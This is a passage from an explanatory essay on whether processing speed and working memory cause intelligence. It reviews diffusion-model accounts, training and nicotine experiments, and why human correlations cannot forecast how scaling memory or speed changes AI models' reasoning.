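The simplest explanation for the link is that some people's nervous systems run faster. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, who spent decades developing this idea, argued in *Clocking the Mind* (2006) that reaction times reflect the biology of the brain more directly than test scores do. He cited a study in which reaction time predicted age at death better than IQ did, and IQ no longer predicted it once the researchers controlled for reaction time. This suggests that reaction time reflects something physical, but poor health could slow people's reactions and shorten their lives even if speed had no effect on how well they reason.

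Brain recordings provide more direct evidence. Schubert and colleagues (2015) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 40 people while they did three simple speed tasks. The timing of the brain's responses and the speed of people's answers were both related to a general factor that also included intelligence. However, the sample was small, and participants ranged in age from 18 to 75, so age differences could have produced part of the pattern.

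Reaction time rises with the number of options people have. The size of that increase excludes the time spent seeing the signal and pressing the button, so a general speed advantage should show up clearly in it. In 1952 William Hick suggested that the increase would be related to IQ and that simple reaction time would not. Early results supported the idea, but Der and Deary report that later work found intelligence to be more strongly related to average reaction times, including simple ones, than to the increase. This counts against a pure speed theory, although the increase is also harder to measure precisely than an average.

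*Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence* reviews evidence that more intelligent people's speed advantage is in higher-order processing, the later and more complex stages of a task. It suggests that this may be because of how their brain networks are organised. A well-organised network could finish sooner because it needs fewer steps or loses less information, even if each nerve cell works at the usual pace.

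### Speed that helps working memory

Speed could also improve reasoning indirectly, by making working memory more effective. Schmitz and Wilhelm describe a theory in which memories fade unless people keep refreshing them, and any other mental work interrupts the refreshing. In a complex span task that allows four seconds for each sum, someone who checks the sum in two seconds rather than three has two seconds left to refresh their memory of the letters, rather than one.

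Their results fit this theory fairly well. Working memory correlated at roughly 0.6 with both speed and reasoning. If speed affected reasoning only through working memory, speed and reasoning should correlate at about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, not far from the 0.43 they found. But other causes could produce the same numbers. Their memory tasks presented items quickly and set response deadlines, which would favour fast people whether or not memories fade.

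Many psychologists have used this idea to explain how reasoning changes with age. In 1996, Astrid Fry and Sandra Hale described a "developmental cascade", in which children's processing gets faster, which improves their working memory and, in turn, their reasoning. *Gaining control*, a study of preschool children, suggests that slow processing may limit how well young children hold information in mind and switch between tasks. Timothy Salthouse proposed that slower processing explains much of the decline in fluid intelligence among older adults.

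Nearly all of children's abilities develop at the same time. A child who processes information faster at ten than at six has also learned more words and become better at following instructions, so it is hard to tell which change improved the child's reasoning.

Some of the slowing in older adults has little to do with thinking. *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence* found that older people were more cautious and took longer over the parts of a task outside the decision itself, such as seeing the question and pressing a key. Age had no consistent relationship with how quickly they gathered evidence for the right answer. The meta-analysis *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* also describes mixed findings, with some studies reporting that older people gather evidence more slowly and others reporting no difference or an advantage.

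If slowing caused the decline in reasoning, as Salthouse's theory holds, slow reactions should come first. Deary, Allerhand and Der followed people in the Glasgow area from age 56 to 69 and found the opposite order. People who were smarter in middle age were faster in old age (*Smarter in middle age*, 2009).

Researchers also disagree about whether speed predicts intelligence after accounting for other abilities. Mashburn and colleagues (2023) describe a 2002 study by Conway and colleagues in which speed did not reliably predict fluid intelligence. The only significant predictor was a part of working memory that Mashburn and colleagues interpret as control of attention. They note that Frischkorn and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in a similar study.

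### Lapses of attention

A person's slowest responses often predict intelligence better than their fastest ones, a pattern psychologists call the worst performance rule. *A Differential–Developmental Model (DDM)* describes how Larson and Alderton discovered it in 1990. They sorted each young adult's reaction times from fastest to slowest and correlated each part of the range with intelligence. The correlation grew steadily stronger towards the slow end.

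Lapses of attention are an obvious explanation. Someone whose mind wanders during one trial in ten could be as quick as anyone on the other nine, so only their slowest times would look unusual. On this account, the link between speed and intelligence comes largely from the ability to stay focused.

Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2021) tested this with 85 people in *Do Attentional Lapses Account for the Worst Performance Rule?* Each person saw 640 digits and judged either their size or whether they were odd, depending on the colour. Every few trials, participants reported whether their mind was on the task. The researchers also measured lapses with a questionnaire, a test of tapping in time with a metronome, and brain recordings. Together these measures accounted for the worst performance rule, but most had small or very small effects individually.

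The worst performance rule may be weaker than its name suggests. *The Worst Performance Rule, or the Not-Best Performance Rule?* (Welhaf, Smeekens and colleagues, 2020) discusses a meta-analysis which found that average response times predict ability about as well as the slowest times, and that both predict it better than the fastest. Schmitz and Wilhelm found that even the fastest quarter of people's responses predicted fluid intelligence almost as well as the slowest quarter, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.44.

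Lapses should also make people's reaction times more variable. Der and Deary found that less intelligent people's reaction times did vary more, but mainly because slower people's times vary more in general. With that effect removed, the correlation between variability and test scores ranged from zero to −0.12. Lapses probably explain some of the link between speed and intelligence, but not most of it.

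### How the diffusion model works

The diffusion model of quick decisions, which the drift rate comes from, can explain slow responses without assuming lapses. In this model, a running total of evidence moves partly at random until it reaches one of two thresholds. Reaching the upper threshold triggers the right answer, and reaching the lower one triggers the wrong answer.

The drift rate, v, is the average movement per second towards the right answer. The boundary separation, a, is the distance between the two thresholds, which is larger for cautious people. The noise, s, sets the size of the random movements. If the total starts halfway between the thresholds, then:

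accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−va/s²))

mean decision time = (a ÷ 2v) × tanh(va ÷ 2s²)

The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1 as the number inside it grows.

With v = 0.2, a = 0.1 and s = 0.1, the quantity va/s² is 2. Accuracy is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²), or 88.1%. The mean decision time is 0.25 × tanh(1), or 0.19 seconds.

These values are realistic. In a letter comparison task, Schmitz and Wilhelm estimated an average drift rate of 0.20 and a slightly more cautious boundary of 0.16. With those estimates, the formulas give an accuracy of 96% and a decision time of 0.37 seconds. The actual accuracy was 95%, and people took 1.01 seconds to respond. They needed about 0.64 seconds of that to see the letters and press a key, so an instant decision would have shortened their response by only about a third.

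The model explains the worst performance rule through drift rate. Sometimes noise pushes the total straight to the right threshold, so even people with a low drift rate give some very fast answers. When noise pushes the other way, a high drift rate soon corrects it, but a low one can leave the total between the thresholds for a long time. People therefore differ most in their slowest responses. Simulations that Schmitz and Wilhelm describe show that differences in drift rate alone can produce the rule.

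### A faster clock or better evidence?

A person could improve at quick choices by processing evidence faster or by getting better evidence. Suppose the brain takes in evidence in small samples, and faster processing doubles the number of samples per second without making each one any better. Average progress per second doubles, so v rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Random errors also build up twice as fast, so s² rises from 0.01 to 0.02. The ratio v/s² stays the same, so the person is just as accurate but decides in half the time.

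Better evidence means each sample points more clearly to the right answer. If v doubles while s² stays at 0.01, accuracy rises to 98.2% and decisions become faster.

| Change | Drift (v) | Noise (s²) | Boundary (a) | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.100 | 88.1% | 0.19 s |
| Clock twice as fast | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.100 | 88.1% | 0.10 s |
| Clock twice as fast, time saved spent on caution | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.164 | 96.4% | 0.19 s |
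| Evidence twice as good | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.100 | 98.2% | 0.12 s |
| Evidence twice as good, time saved spent on caution | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.153 | 99.8% | 0.19 s |

A faster clock improves accuracy only if the person uses the saved time to gather more evidence. The person in the example could set the thresholds 64% further apart and still answer in 0.19 seconds, which would raise their accuracy to 96.4%.

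Better evidence helps more than a faster clock, even when people use all the time they save. To reach 99.8% accuracy in 0.19 seconds, a person would need either evidence twice as good or a clock four times as fast. Random errors partly cancel out as samples accumulate, but it takes four times as many samples to halve the error in their average.

Extra speed can also reduce accuracy. If a person has misunderstood the question, the evidence may tend to point towards the wrong answer, which gives a negative drift rate. With v = −0.2, they would be right only 11.9% of the time. If their clock doubled in speed and they used the time saved to be more cautious, that would fall to 3.6%.

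The model describes quick choices between two given answers, so it is only a rough guide to harder reasoning. Someone solving a difficult matrix problem has to think of the right rule before they can weigh the evidence for it. Extra time might help them think of it, or they might spend it checking the same wrong idea.

### Do intelligent people have better evidence?

If intelligence depended mainly on the quality of evidence, more intelligent people should have higher drift rates, and several studies have found that they do. Schmiedek and colleagues (2007) fitted the diffusion model to people's performance on a set of easy choice tasks. Drift rate was the best predictor of both working memory and reasoning, ahead of caution and the time people spent seeing the question and responding.

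Later studies broadly agree, though the size of the relationship varies. Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information*, estimated drift rates for 148 people on tasks of attention, memory updating and switching, and concluded that these tasks have little in common beyond the general speed at which people take in information. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* (2026) combined drift rates from five tasks and found that they correlated with every other ability in the study. The result held when people took the tests again.

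Schmitz and Wilhelm found weaker relationships. Drift rate predicted fluid intelligence at 0.29 in their letter, number and symbol comparison tasks and at only 0.15 in simpler tasks, which was not statistically significant. Average reaction time was a stronger predictor, with a correlation of −0.46. They suggest that fitting the model may spread the useful information across several quantities, and that their tasks produced too few errors for the model's advantages to appear.

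A high drift rate could come from better evidence or from a faster clock. *Cognitive Models in Intelligence Research* explains that researchers usually have to fix the noise at a standard value, such as 0.1 or 1, to estimate the other parameters. If someone's clock doubled in speed, the fitted model would therefore show a drift rate 41% higher and a boundary 29% narrower, with no change in the noise. *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule* accordingly describes drift rate as a signal-to-noise ratio, though it also treats drift rate as a measure of processing speed.

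Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026), in *The diffusion model’s drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*, tried to separate speed from efficiency with a different model, in which evidence for each answer builds up in its own total and the first total to reach a threshold decides the answer. They call the average of the two rates the speed of evidence accumulation, and the gap between them its efficiency. Suppose the right answer gains 3 units per second and the wrong one gains 1. If the rates rise to 4 and 2, the person gathers more evidence overall, but the gap stays the same. If the rates instead change to 4 and 0, the person gathers the same amount of evidence overall but distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one much better.

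They fitted both models to data from about 1,070 young adults, more than 9,000 children aged nine or ten, and 226 people recruited online. Drift rate correlated at 0.59 to 0.89 with efficiency, but at only 0.14 to 0.35 with speed. In the two larger groups, they also compared each measure with scores on a broad set of cognitive tests. Efficiency on a 2-back memory task explained about 20% of the variance in overall test scores among both adults and children, while speed explained less than 1%.

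The 20% is partly due to the 2-back itself being a working memory test. On an easier version, in which people only had to recognise a target picture, efficiency explained 5% of the variance among adults and 15% among children. Speed still explained less than 1%.

These results are good evidence that intelligence has more to do with picking out relevant information than taking in more information of any kind. They are less conclusive about whether a faster clock contributes to intelligence. Weigard and colleagues had to fix part of the noise in their model, so a clock that sped up everything equally would appear as a lower threshold rather than a higher speed. They acknowledge that neither of their measures exactly matches what psychologists have traditionally meant by processing speed.

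A faster clock wouldn't change accuracy unless people also became more cautious. Consistent with this, people with higher fluid intelligence were faster but hardly more accurate in Schmitz and Wilhelm's tasks, with a correlation of only −0.09 between reasoning and errors. But people got at least 93% of the answers right on average in every task, which left little room for better evidence to improve accuracy. None of these studies changed how fast anyone thought, so they can't show whether a faster clock would improve a person's reasoning.

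## Does raising a person's memory or speed make them more intelligent?

People with larger working memories tend to reason better, but that doesn't show that enlarging someone's working memory would improve their reasoning. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) points out that some people may put little effort into tests of any kind, which would lower both their memory and reasoning scores. Better reasoning could also raise memory scores, because a good reasoner may think of better ways to remember a list.

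A forecast that more memory or speed will improve reasoning is a claim about the effect of a change, so it needs evidence from experiments. Ideally, researchers would increase either memory or speed in a randomly chosen group, leave everyone else unchanged, and compare the two groups' reasoning. Psychologists have tried this for memory, mostly through training, and for speed, through training and drugs.

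### The first n-back training study

*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues, 2008) reported that practising a memory task had raised young adults' fluid intelligence. The task was the dual n-back, a harder version of the n-back. A square appears somewhere on a screen while a voice reads out a letter. The person presses one key if the square is where it was n steps earlier, and another if the letter is the same as it was then. The software raised n when people did well and lowered it when they struggled.

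People trained for about 25 minutes a day for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. They and untrained control groups solved matrix problems before and after this period. The trained groups improved more, and the gain grew with the amount of training. Gwern Branwen's *Dual n-Back Meta-Analysis* quotes a sceptical psychologist, David Hambrick, who calculated that the result implied a gain of six IQ points after six hours of training.

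The result combined four small studies, which Redick, Shipstead and colleagues later criticized in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*. Some of the groups had only seven or eight people. The 8-day groups took a different matrix test from the others, and the 19-day groups had 20 minutes for their test while the 12-day and 17-day groups had 10. The apparent effect of longer training therefore can't be separated from the effect of these differences in testing. Two of the four studies found a benefit and two didn't. The 17-day study was the only one in which the trained group started level with the controls and finished well ahead, and it had just eight people in each group.

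Hagemann and colleagues note that the training improved digit span but not reading span, a complex span task. If complex span is the better measure of working memory, people's reasoning improved even though the working memory that was supposed to improve it didn't change much.

### A replication with better controls

The control groups in 2008 were passive, meaning they took the tests twice and did no training in between. People who have spent weeks on a demanding programme may expect to do better on the second test, and may try harder. An active control group does other training that is just as demanding but shouldn't affect the ability being tested.

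Redick and colleagues used both kinds of control group in their 2013 replication. Of the 73 young adults in the final sample, 24 trained on the dual n-back, 20 did no training, and 29 practised visual search by finding an F among Es and Ts. Earlier research had found that visual search ability was unrelated to working memory capacity. Both training groups did 20 sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. Everyone took 17 tests, including eight of fluid intelligence, before, halfway through and after the training period.

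In the n-back group, 22 of the 24 people reached a higher level of the task in the last session than in the first, but the group gained no advantage on any of the 17 tests. In Branwen's data, they solved an average of 6.25 out of 12 Raven's problems after training, compared with 6.24 for the visual search group and 6 for the people who did nothing.

Ten of the 23 people in the n-back group reported that the study had changed how they carried out their daily activities, compared with five of 49 in the other two groups. One said it had improved their ability to multitask, but the three multitasking tests showed no such improvement. Researchers therefore can't rely on people's own impressions to judge whether brain training works.

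The study was large enough to detect a gain like the one claimed in 2008, but it could easily have missed a small one. With groups of 24 and 29, the margin of error on a single test is roughly half a standard deviation, or about eight IQ points. Three of the reasoning tests were also so short and easy that many people scored near the maximum from the start.

### Combining the studies

A meta-analysis can give a more precise estimate by pooling studies this small. Au and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of n-back training and found that it raised fluid intelligence scores by 0.24 standard deviations, or 3.6 IQ points.

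Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme disputed this the same year. The Psychonomic Society's *Training of intelligence* lists their three objections: the meta-analysis left out relevant studies, ignored differences between the groups before training, and didn't separate active from passive controls carefully enough. In their own analysis, the gain was 0.13 standard deviations. With active controls only, it fell to 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

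Au, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2016), in *There is no convincing evidence that working memory training is NOT effective*, replied that their critics had counted some groups several times and included a large study that didn't involve n-back training. They also argued that if expectations explained the gains, passive control groups should improve less than active ones between the two tests. The passive groups improved slightly more, by 0.28 standard deviations against 0.08. The studies with passive controls found larger effects because their trained groups did unusually well, and nobody has established why.

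That is a reasonable objection to blaming the control groups, but it doesn't show that the training effect is real. Expectations could also have raised the trained groups' scores, and an effect that appears mainly in studies with weaker controls is hard to trust whatever the reason. Only four studies used both kinds of control group. They found almost no difference between the two, but the margin of error was about 0.3 standard deviations, which is larger than the disputed training effect.

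Branwen's meta-analysis of 74 comparisons up to 2016 also found a larger gain in studies with passive controls (0.49 standard deviations) than in those with active controls (0.14, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.31). People who trained for longer gained no more than people who trained briefly. Branwen calculated that a single experiment would need about 805 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.14, but most of the trained groups had fewer than 30.

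### Better memory scores, same reasoning scores

Psychologists call improvement on tasks similar to the practised one near transfer, and improvement on quite different tasks far transfer. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme's *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (2016) combines 145 comparisons from 87 publications on many kinds of memory training. According to Hagemann and colleagues' summary, people improved by about 0.8 standard deviations on the tasks they had practised or close copies, by 0.3 on other working memory tasks, and by less than 0.1 on tests of reasoning, reading and arithmetic.

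Several trials fit this pattern. In *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues found that practising complex span tasks helped people only with similar tasks that used different materials. In *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory*, Żelechowska, Sarzyńska and Nęcka (2017) found better working memory but no gain in intelligence among 69 children aged eight to ten. Redick and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Seidler and colleagues in which dual n-back training improved operation span, a rather different memory task, but not scores on three reasoning tests.

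Other trials found no near transfer either. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, young adults kept their improvement on the dual n-back for at least six months but did no better on other memory tests. Guye and von Bastian (2017) gave 142 adults aged 65 to 80 25 sessions of either working memory training or visual search practice. Using several tests of each ability, they found consistent evidence that the memory training did not improve performance on other working memory tasks or on reasoning.

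*Training Working Memory for Two Years* (2022) reports the longest of these trials, in which 112 students, who were in ninth grade at the start, practised varied memory tasks for about 40 hours over two years. Their working memory scores rose substantially, but their fluid intelligence rose by only 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance. The study measured both as latent variables, so a quirk of one test is unlikely to explain the result.

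In *Working memory training won't make you more intelligent*, Young reports the researchers' view that education is the only kind of brain training known to raise intelligence consistently. Education involves several hours of varied work a day for many years, far more than 40 hours of memory tasks.

### The man who could remember 79 digits

*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes an undergraduate, SF, with average memory and intelligence. His digit span grew from 7 to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice with random digits over about 20 months.

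SF was a keen long-distance runner, and he turned groups of digits into running times. He could remember 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group of digits made no sense as a time, he often turned it into someone's age. He then organised these groups into larger ones, so that he could recall them in order.

After three months of practice, Ericsson and colleagues tested him with letters instead of digits, and his span dropped to about six. He had been using his knowledge of running to remember digits as running times, which he couldn't do with consonants. They concluded that his short-term memory capacity hadn't changed, and that he had learned to store digits in long-term memory and retrieve them quickly.

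The correlation between digit span and intelligence comes from people who mostly haven't practised, and it no longer applies once someone has found a way to raise their score directly. SF's digit span had become 11 times as long, and predicting his IQ from that correlation would have put it far above that of anyone who has ever lived.

### Does failed training show that memory isn't the bottleneck?

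Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, concluded from the training studies that the strong correlation between working memory and fluid intelligence must have some cause other than limited working memory holding back reasoning. Training had improved people's scores on many working memory tasks without any meaningful gain in fluid intelligence. If limited working memory were holding reasoning back, more of it should have helped.

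This argument assumes that training gave people larger working memories. They may only have learned how to do the tasks, as SF did. *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?* raises the possibility that people's spans improve because they develop strategies that work only for certain tasks. Redick and colleagues' volunteers mentioned several strategies when asked what advice they would give a friend, including grouping the items in threes and picturing each letter inside its square. The person who reached the highest level, a 10-back, used both. Neither strategy helps much with working out the rule behind a matrix problem. If strategies like these explain the gains, the studies never tested what a larger working memory would do.

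Even if the gains on other memory tasks were entirely real, they were too small to provide a strong test of whether improving working memory raises intelligence. Suppose training raises working memory by 0.3 standard deviations, as the 2016 meta-analysis suggests, and the whole correlation of 0.72 between working memory and fluid intelligence is causal. Fluid intelligence should then rise by 0.3 × 0.72, or about 0.22 standard deviations, which is three IQ points. Branwen's confidence interval for studies with active controls includes both zero and 0.22. The average of less than 0.1 in the larger meta-analysis is evidence against an effect that large, but part of the 0.3 is probably strategy, which would make the expected gain smaller.

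The two-year trial is the best evidence for Branwen's view, because the students practised many different tasks and their working memory scores rose by much more than usual. A single trick like SF's couldn't have produced that. But the researchers measured working memory with the same tasks the students had been practising, and two years is long enough to learn a separate trick for each one. The estimated effect on fluid intelligence is also imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from roughly −0.16 to 0.32 standard deviations.

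The reply to Branwen is somewhat more convincing than the original inference. If training enlarged a general memory store, it would be hard to explain why it often fails to improve performance on unfamiliar memory tasks. But in a few studies, such as Seidler and colleagues', people did improve on a different kind of memory task and still reasoned no better. Those results are evidence against memory being the main limit on reasoning, but weaker evidence against it being one of several limits, since training would have left the others in place.

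The evidence is much stronger on the practical question of whether training raises intelligence. A few weeks of working memory training doesn't make healthy people noticeably more intelligent, and any effect is probably smaller than two or three IQ points.

### Taking working memory away

It is easier to reduce the working memory available to someone than to increase it. Hagemann and colleagues asked 60 students to solve Raven's problems while a metronome ticked once a second. One group had to say a random digit at every tick, which is demanding because people have to keep track of what they've said and avoid patterns. Another group counted from one to four over and over, a third tapped four keys in order, and the last group ignored the metronome.

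Only the random digits lowered scores, and they accounted for 15% of the variance in the number of problems people solved. Counting and tapping, which are meant to occupy the simple stores for sounds and positions, made no detectable difference. The drop in scores with random digits is good evidence that reasoning depends on some part of working memory.

Hagemann and colleagues then repeated the experiment with complex span tasks in place of Raven's problems. The extra tasks now explained 40% of the variance in span scores. If working memory and fluid intelligence were the same thing, the extra tasks should have impaired both about equally. The comparison is approximate, since each experiment had only about 15 people per group, but it fits the view that reasoning also depends on abilities other than working memory.

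These experiments don't show that extra working memory would help. Someone who needs 20 minutes to finish an exam will lose marks if given only ten, but won't gain any if given an hour. Producing random digits also takes up attention, so the lower scores may not reflect a shortage of storage at all.

### Making people faster

Nicotine speeds up people's reactions, so researchers can use it to change mental speed without practice. In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) gave the same people nicotine through the skin in one session and a placebo in another. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which. With nicotine, people were quicker to judge whether a digit had been in a list they had just seen, and an electrical brain response called the P3 came sooner. Their intelligence test scores did not change significantly. Schubert and colleagues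 concluded that speed doesn't cause intelligence, and that some structural feature of the brain may affect both.

*Faster equals smarter?*, a conference summary by Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, reports a nicotine experiment with 47 participants. Nicotine explained 8% of the variance in reaction times (p = 0.026) and 5% of the variance in intelligence scores (p = 0.078). The first p-value is just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance and the second is just above it, so the experiment doesn't show that nicotine affected speed without affecting intelligence.

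Even if speed were a cause of intelligence, a small boost in speed would probably not produce a detectable gain in intelligence. Suppose nicotine made people faster by 0.2 standard deviations, and the 0.43 correlation between speed and fluid intelligence were entirely causal. The expected gain would be 0.2 × 0.43 × 15, or about 1.3 IQ points. With 47 people tested twice, and a correlation of 0.8 between their two scores, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, so an effect of that size would usually go undetected.

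An earlier experiment found the opposite. In *Smoking and Raven IQ* (1994), people scored significantly higher on Raven's matrices when they smoked than when they didn't. But they knew whether they had smoked, so their expectations could have influenced their scores. Nicotine may also improve attention, so the higher scores weren't necessarily due to speed.

Training can produce much larger gains on speed tests than nicotine does. The ACTIVE trial, which Karlene Ball and colleagues first reported in 2002, randomly assigned 2,832 people aged 65 to 94 to training in speed, reasoning or memory, or to no training. The speed group had ten sessions of about an hour, in which they identified objects shown on a screen for shorter and shorter times, often while also locating a second object.

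Immediately after training, 87% of the speed group had reliably improved on the speed tests, and the group scored nearly 1.5 standard deviations higher on average than the untrained group. Ten years later, it was still ahead by about 0.7 standard deviations. But it did no better than the untrained group on tests of reasoning or memory. The reasoning group improved at reasoning by about half a standard deviation, but did not improve at speed.

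If a gain of 1.5 standard deviations in general mental speed improved reasoning in line with the 0.43 correlation, the speed group should have gained nearly ten IQ points. With roughly 700 people in each group, a gain that large would almost certainly have shown up. A smaller trial, *Working memory training in healthy young adults* (2017), also found that six weeks of speed training didn't raise intelligence scores compared with no training.

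As with memory training, people may have learned something narrower than general speed. The speed tests in the ACTIVE trial were very similar to the exercises people had practised, and after two years the speed group was no faster at everyday tasks, such as responding to road signs. The trial is strong evidence that this kind of practice doesn't improve reasoning, but much weaker evidence against Jensen's idea that a faster nervous system makes people more intelligent. Ten hours of spotting objects on a screen probably didn't speed up anyone's nervous system.

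## Can differences between people predict what happens when a machine is scaled up?

Experiments have changed people's memory and speed only slightly, and often only on the tasks they practised. Forecasters using the human evidence therefore have to rely mainly on correlations, which describe how people differ from one another. But they need to predict what happens when developers give a machine more memory or speed, often many times more. A correlation that is accurate for people can still lead to a wrong prediction about that change.

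### Differences between people and changes within a person

Skilled typists are usually both faster and more accurate than beginners. Suppose Ana types 40 words per minute and gets 6% of them wrong, while Ben types 80 and gets 2% wrong. Between them, each extra 10 words per minute goes with an error rate one percentage point lower. But if Ana tries to type 80 words per minute tomorrow, she will make more mistakes, because Ben's speed comes from years of practice that she hasn't had.

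The Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over much of the twentieth century, may be a similar case. A blog post by Thompson (2014), *Memory span*, reprints the summary of a conference talk by the psychologist Gilles Gignac, who compared average digit spans from 1923 to 2008 in samples totalling about 7,000 people and found no rise in forward or backward span. If that is right, populations became better at intelligence tests without remembering more digits, even though people with longer spans score higher at any given time. The finding is not secure, because Thompson adds that another researcher reanalysed the data and reached a somewhat different conclusion.

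### Shared causes

Two abilities can also correlate because something else improves both. Suppose childhood health correlates at 0.7 with memory and at 0.7 with reasoning, and nothing else connects them. Memory and reasoning will then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, close to the average that Ackerman and colleagues found in 2005, yet doubling everyone's memory would not improve their reasoning. Shared causes probably don't explain all of the correlation in people, since they do worse at Raven's problems when they have to produce random digits at the same time. But the correlation alone can't show how much reasoning would change if only memory were changed.

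Comparisons between AI models have the same problem. A developer's newest model often has a longer context window than its last, but it also has better training data, more computation and newer training methods. Reasoning scores would therefore rise with window length even if longer windows did not improve reasoning.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a model's release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores on five widely used AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Anything else that grew steadily over the same years, such as the height of a child born in 2019, would also correlate with the scores.

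### A machine that repeats 50 digits

A typical child grows about six centimetres a year between the ages of four and ten, from roughly 102 to 138 centimetres. A straight line through those heights is very accurate for a seven-year-old, but extended to age 40 it gives a height of 3.18 metres.

Predicting a machine's intelligence from its memory means making the same kind of leap. Suppose people can repeat seven digits on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3 digits, and that digit span correlates with IQ at 0.5. The best guess for the IQ of a system that repeats 50 digits is then

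100 + 15 × 0.5 × (50 − 7) ÷ 1.3 = 348

That is nearly 250 points above average. The 1.3 is only a plausible value, but other values also give absurd results. A standard deviation of two digits would still give an IQ of 261. Gignac's talk gives a more direct estimate of about four IQ points per extra digit, which leads to an IQ of 272.

No test could produce such a score, because IQ only ranks people, and on the usual bell curve the top-ranked person out of eight billion would score about 195. The same calculation also gives a predicted IQ of nearly six million for a one-line computer program that prints whatever someone types into it, because the program can repeat a million digits.

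The same difficulty arises with real language models. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) found that all nine models they tested could repeat 20 digits perfectly, while people averaged 6.88. Under the assumptions above, repeating 20 digits implies an IQ of 175 for all nine, from small models with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to GPT-5.4.

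The correlation doesn't rule out this prediction, but nobody would seriously make it, because people know how a computer program repeats digits. A long digit span is a sign of good concentration and other useful traits in a person, but not in a program. The same caution applies to context windows, which have grown by far more than the sevenfold increase from seven digits to 50.

### Does more memory keep helping within the human range?

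David Wechsler, who designed the most widely used IQ tests, believed that a longer memory span brought no intellectual benefit beyond a basic minimum. Gignac tested this with data from 2,200 people who had taken a recent version of Wechsler's adult test. The relationship between span and IQ was almost perfectly linear, so the step from a span of eight digits to nine came with about the same difference in IQ as the step from five to six.

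This is good evidence against Wechsler's view. It doesn't help much with machines, because a short piece of a curve can look straight. Imagine that a person's score on some reasoning test follows this rule:

score = 200 × span ÷ (span + 20)

The rule has diminishing returns, and no span can bring the score up to 200. But between five and nine digits, the curve stays within one point of a straight line, a difference that ordinary noise in the tests would hide. At 50 digits, the straight line predicts 288, but the true score is 143.

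Spearman's law of diminishing returns is Charles Spearman's observation that scores on different mental tests correlate less strongly among more able people. It does not describe what happens when a machine is scaled up. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel found the same pattern in 1989, with the highest correlations in groups with low IQs. Researchers still dispute how large the effect is and whether it is real. One objection is that many tests have too few hard questions, which lowers the correlations among able people.

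Spearman's law can be true even if the line between span and IQ is straight. Each extra digit of span might go with four more IQ points among able people, as it does among everyone else, but their scores might be scattered more widely around the line. Span would then predict IQ less accurately at the top of the human range, where any extrapolation to more capable machines has to begin.

### Chimpanzees that remember numbers

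Comparing species is another way to see whether the human pattern holds outside the human range. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat university students at a memory task. Five numerals appeared at scattered places on a touchscreen for about a fifth of a second, and then white squares covered them. The participants had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. Ayumu got about 80% of the trials right, while the students got about 40%.

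Ayumu had practised the task far more than the students he outperformed. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and a colleague gave two people extended practice, and both became as accurate as Ayumu. His result is therefore not a clear exception to the human correlation, even though the students could easily have beaten him at algebra.

The chimpanzee results therefore suggest that a memory score means little unless we know how the subject achieved it, as the undergraduate who learned to recall 79 digits also showed. They are poor evidence that any animal has a better working memory than people do.

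### When something else is in short supply

A bakery has enough oven space for 100 loaves a day but only enough flour for 60. A second oven won't increase its output. Doubling the flour will raise output to 100 loaves, the most the oven can bake. If most bakeries in a town are short of oven space, the ones with bigger ovens will sell more bread, and someone who studied that town would wrongly advise this bakery to add an oven.

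In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that people and AI models are limited by different things on the same memory test. The test hides a token in one of several boxes, and the player opens boxes one at a time to find it. The token then moves to a box that hasn't held it before. A good player avoids reopening boxes known to be empty. The best possible score is 1.

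Eleven people averaged 0.900 when they had to remember their moves and 0.981 when they could see a full record of them. All of them blamed their mistakes on forgetting which boxes they had opened. With the record in view, they had almost no difficulty with the rest of the task.

The AI models always had the full record in their context windows and didn't need to remember anything, so more storage would have helped the people but not the models. Several models still scored close to zero on the hardest version that used images. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 0.631 on one version with images alone and 0.989 when a text description accompanied them, although the text added no new information about the boxes. Automatic notes that restated the position at every turn made no significant difference on average.

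Some of the models' errors probably came from misreading the images rather than from poor reasoning. The weaker models often chose boxes that didn't exist, which suggests that they had misread the picture, and on text versions the best models did at least as well as people. On images, the stronger models mostly made mistakes in keeping track of the game, though misreading a picture could also cause some of these. A longer context window could not fix either problem.

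### Abilities that help one another grow

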